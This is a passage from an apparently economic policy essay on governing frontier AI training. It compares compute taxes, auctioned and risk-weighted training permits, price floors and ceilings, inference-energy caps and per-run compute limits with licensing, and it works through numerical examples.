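The Sanders bill would affect training more than the other proposals, even though the tax doesn't depend on how much a company trains. Whenever a company issued new shares, the government could take more to keep its half. If a developer sold new shares to pay for a $10 billion training run, the run would have to add $20 billion to the company's value before its private shareholders broke even. The government would also have seats on each board in proportion to its stake, and its directors could vote only to advance certain public interests, including safety. They might vote to stop a run, which makes the bill closer to public control of training than to a price on it.

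### Spending the money, and coming to need it

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to fund oversight, to correct harm, and to share out AI's costs and gains. Oversight is cheap compared with training. A 1 percent tax on $44 billion of research compute would raise $440 million, 44 times the $10 million that ChinaTalk mentions for CAISI, the US government's testing centre. A rate that low would barely change how much anyone trains. A government can therefore fund inspectors with a small charge and decide separately whether to use a large one to slow developers down.

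IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* suggests reserving AI tax revenue for purposes such as AI safety research, much as American petrol taxes pay for roads. This would fund work that neither liability nor a training tax encourages by itself. But a legislature can easily cut the ordinary budget of the agency that receives the money by the same amount, so that the agency's total funding doesn't rise.

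A tax high enough to nearly halt training would also raise too little to pay for enforcement. At $10 billion per unit in the first example, nobody trains openly and the tax raises nothing, but inspectors still have to look for secret training runs, which have become more tempting. The agency would therefore do better with an ordinary budget, or with a reserve that it filled in the early years, than by relying on current tax revenue.

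A government that depends on revenue from the tax also has a reason to want more training. In the first example, a finance minister with a deficit could cut the tax from $8 billion to $5 billion per unit. Training would rise from 20 units to 50, and revenue would rise by $90 billion to $250 billion. Auctions create the same incentive, because selling 50 permits at $5 billion each would also raise $250 billion.

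American states have been in this position with tobacco. In 1998 the cigarette companies agreed to pay them more than $200 billion over 25 years, in amounts that depended on how many cigarettes they sold. Some states borrowed against the future payments. In 2003 Philip Morris warned that a $12 billion bond required by an Illinois court might prevent it from paying the states, and many of their attorneys general asked for a smaller bond. Local governments may end up in the same position with AI, since Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* says data centres contribute especially large sums to their budgets.

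A public fund that owns half the industry would have the strongest interest of all in rapid progress. If a safety rule reduced the value of the Sanders fund by a fifth, every American would lose about $200 a year. Al Jazeera's *من سيدفع الضرائب في عصر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* reports that critics of public shareholdings warn of this conflict between the state's financial interest and its role as regulator. Congress could reduce the problem by letting an independent agency set the tax rate or the number of permits, and by using the proceeds only for spending it can halt, such as paying off debt.

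### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes combining a cap, a price and a safety assessment. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute and other signs of capability, and caps the total compute for those runs over a period. Developers buy permits at auction and may trade them. Before a run, independent evaluators give the developer a risk multiplier, which is lower if the developer's safeguards are stronger. The developer must hold permits for the run's compute times the multiplier. Random audits and rising penalties are meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion, and some of the auction revenue would pay for audits and testing in countries that lack them.

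Christoph doesn't say what the multipliers should be. Suppose they range from 0.5 to 2 and a permit costs $8 billion. For a run of 10 units, the safest developer needs

10 × 0.5 = 5 permits, or $40 billion,

and the least safe needs

10 × 2 = 20 permits, or $160 billion.

The $120 billion difference gives developers a strong incentive to invest in safety, which a flat FLOP tax doesn't, but also a strong incentive to mislead the evaluators. Like a licensing regulator, the evaluators would have to make most of their judgement before the model existed. If a checkpoint halfway through the run showed that the multiplier should be 2 instead of 0.5, the developer would need 15 more permits, and there might be none for sale.

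The multipliers also loosen the cap. Twenty permits cover 10 units of training if every developer has a multiplier of 2, and 40 units if every developer has 0.5. This is sensible if developers with the lower multiplier are four times safer per unit. If the evaluators are too generous, developers train twice as much as the government intended.

Christoph points out that the European carbon market also began badly, with too many permits and a price crash, and that covered emissions have since fallen by about 47 percent. Regulators had years to correct those errors, and the excess emissions did limited harm in the meantime. Europe's market also covers thousands of power stations and factories. If frontier runs are as rare as Belfield expects, a market in training permits might see ten purchases a year. That is too few to set a reliable price, and one developer could push the price up by refusing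 to sell. The saving from letting developers trade would therefore be uncertain.

### Cap-and-trade for a different purpose

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme sounds similar but would leave training alone. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies and universities compete, and they think a cap on training would damage research. Their cap therefore applies to the power that companies use to run finished models for customers. By their figures, OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, which comes to

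2.5 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹⁴ × 365 ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year,

or about twice the training run in the first section. A company that used its permits up could move the idle chips to training, so this cap might even speed up the development of new models.

Their mathematics does show something useful about free permits. In their model, a company that pays a for each unit of computing, and can buy or sell permits at a price b, uses

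(k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

units, where k measures how quickly more computing improves its results. If k is 1, a is 0.01 and b is 0.03, it uses 5 units instead of the 10 it would use without the scheme. The number of free permits doesn't appear in the formula. A company with plenty of them still cuts back, because each permit it uses is one it can't sell. So giving permits away changes who gets the money without weakening the incentive.

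This holds only if using more doesn't earn a company more free permits later. Bornstein and Bedi would base each company's allocation on its recent computing, multiplied by a benchmark for power use. A company whose efficiency exactly matched the benchmark and that did 10 percent more computing would soon receive about 10 percent more permits, which would remove most of its reason to hold back. Applied to training, this method would reward developers for large runs, whereas a fixed allocation or an auction would not.

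They also mention a refundable deposit, which a developer would pay before training and get back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set time. The deposit raises lasting revenue only if the model causes such problems, so a treasury wouldn't come to depend on it. But the developer can't lose more than the deposit, and a model might cause its worst harm after the refund.

### A price floor and a price ceiling

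The economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed combining a cap with a tax in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976). The government issues a fixed number of permits but keeps their price between a floor and a ceiling. If the price falls to the floor, it buys permits back or refuses to auction them for less. If the price rises to the ceiling, it sells as many extra permits as anyone wants at that price.

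Take the cap of 20 units, with a floor of $7 billion and a ceiling of $9 billion. Suppose that demand could be 20 units higher or lower than expected at every price:

| Rule | Demand as expected | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $8 billion per unit | 20 units, $160 billion | 40 units, $320 billion | No training, no revenue |
| Cap of 20 units, auctioned | 20 units, $160 billion | 20 units, $200 billion | 20 units, $120 billion |
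| Cap with floor and ceiling | 20 units, $160 billion | 30 units, $270 billion | 10 units, $70 billion |

The combined rule lets training respond to demand, but only half as much as the tax does. That response is exactly right if the harm from another unit rises by $0.1 billion with each unit, as fast as its value to developers falls. In that case, a simple tax and a simple cap are equally good in Weitzman's comparison, and the combined rule is better than both. The best combined rule can't be worse than a tax or a cap, because it becomes a tax if the floor and ceiling are set at the same price and a cap if they are removed.

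California's carbon market has a price floor and a price ceiling. For AI, the floor is much easier to defend, because it keeps training from becoming cheap when demand slumps and protects auction revenue. The ceiling lets developers exceed the cap if they pay enough. This makes sense if exceeding the cap does only a little more harm, but not if the danger jumps somewhere between 20 and 30 units. The price may also reach the ceiling because a discovery has made models both more profitable and more dangerous. A government worried about either possibility could keep the floor and omit the ceiling.

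### When the danger is a single large run

Permits limit the total amount of training. Suppose developers used 100 units of compute in ten runs of 10 units each, and the government then capped the total at 20 units by issuing 20 permits. One developer could buy all the permits and do a single run of 20 units. Total training would fall by 80 percent, but the largest run would double in size. If models became uncontrollable only above 15 units, none of the earlier runs would have produced an uncontrollable model, but the cap would still allow a run that did.

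Even without a jump, gathering the permits into one run undoes part of the benefit. In the earlier example where risk rises with the square of compute, a run of x units does 0.1x² billion dollars of expected harm:

| Training runs | Total compute | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 10 units, before the cap | 100 units | $100 billion |
| One of 20 units | 20 units | $40 billion |
| Four of 5 units | 20 units | $10 billion |
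| One of 40 units, at half the usual risk | 40 units | $80 billion |

The last row can occur under risk-weighted permits if one developer earns a multiplier of 0.5 and buys every permit. Even if its safeguards really halve the risk, expected harm falls by only a fifth from its starting level.

The regulator could also let the multiplier rise with the size of the run. If a run of x units needed x²/10 permits, a run of 10 units would need 10 permits and a run of 20 would need 40, twice as many as exist. The largest possible run would be about 14 units, and total expected harm could not exceed $20 billion. This works if the regulator knows roughly how risk grows with compute, but it still allows a run of 14 units when the danger begins at 12.

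A limit on each run deals with that case. The essay Keep the Future Human argues for a hard cap on the computation that goes into any one neural network. With a limit of 5 units per run, developers would have to divide the 20 permits among at least four runs. The limit would also have to cover later training of the same model. A licence for each run below the limit would let officials check security, containment and the abilities of checkpoints, none of which a permit reveals.

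The two instruments could be combined. A developer would apply for a licence, and the regulator would decide whether the run may go ahead, how large it may be and what risk multiplier applies. The developer would then buy its permits at an auction with a price floor. If the regulator stopped the run halfway, the developer could resell its unused permits. For a run of 10 units at $8 billion per permit and a multiplier of 1, it would recover up to $40 billion, which should make it less determined to fight the decision. The law would need to state that owning a permit gives no right to train. The 1990 American law that created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide likewise declared that they were not property, so that the government could cancel them without compensation.

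With about ten frontier runs a year, this design would control danger mostly through the licence. The auction would mainly decide which approved runs went first and prevent developers from keeping the scarcity rent.
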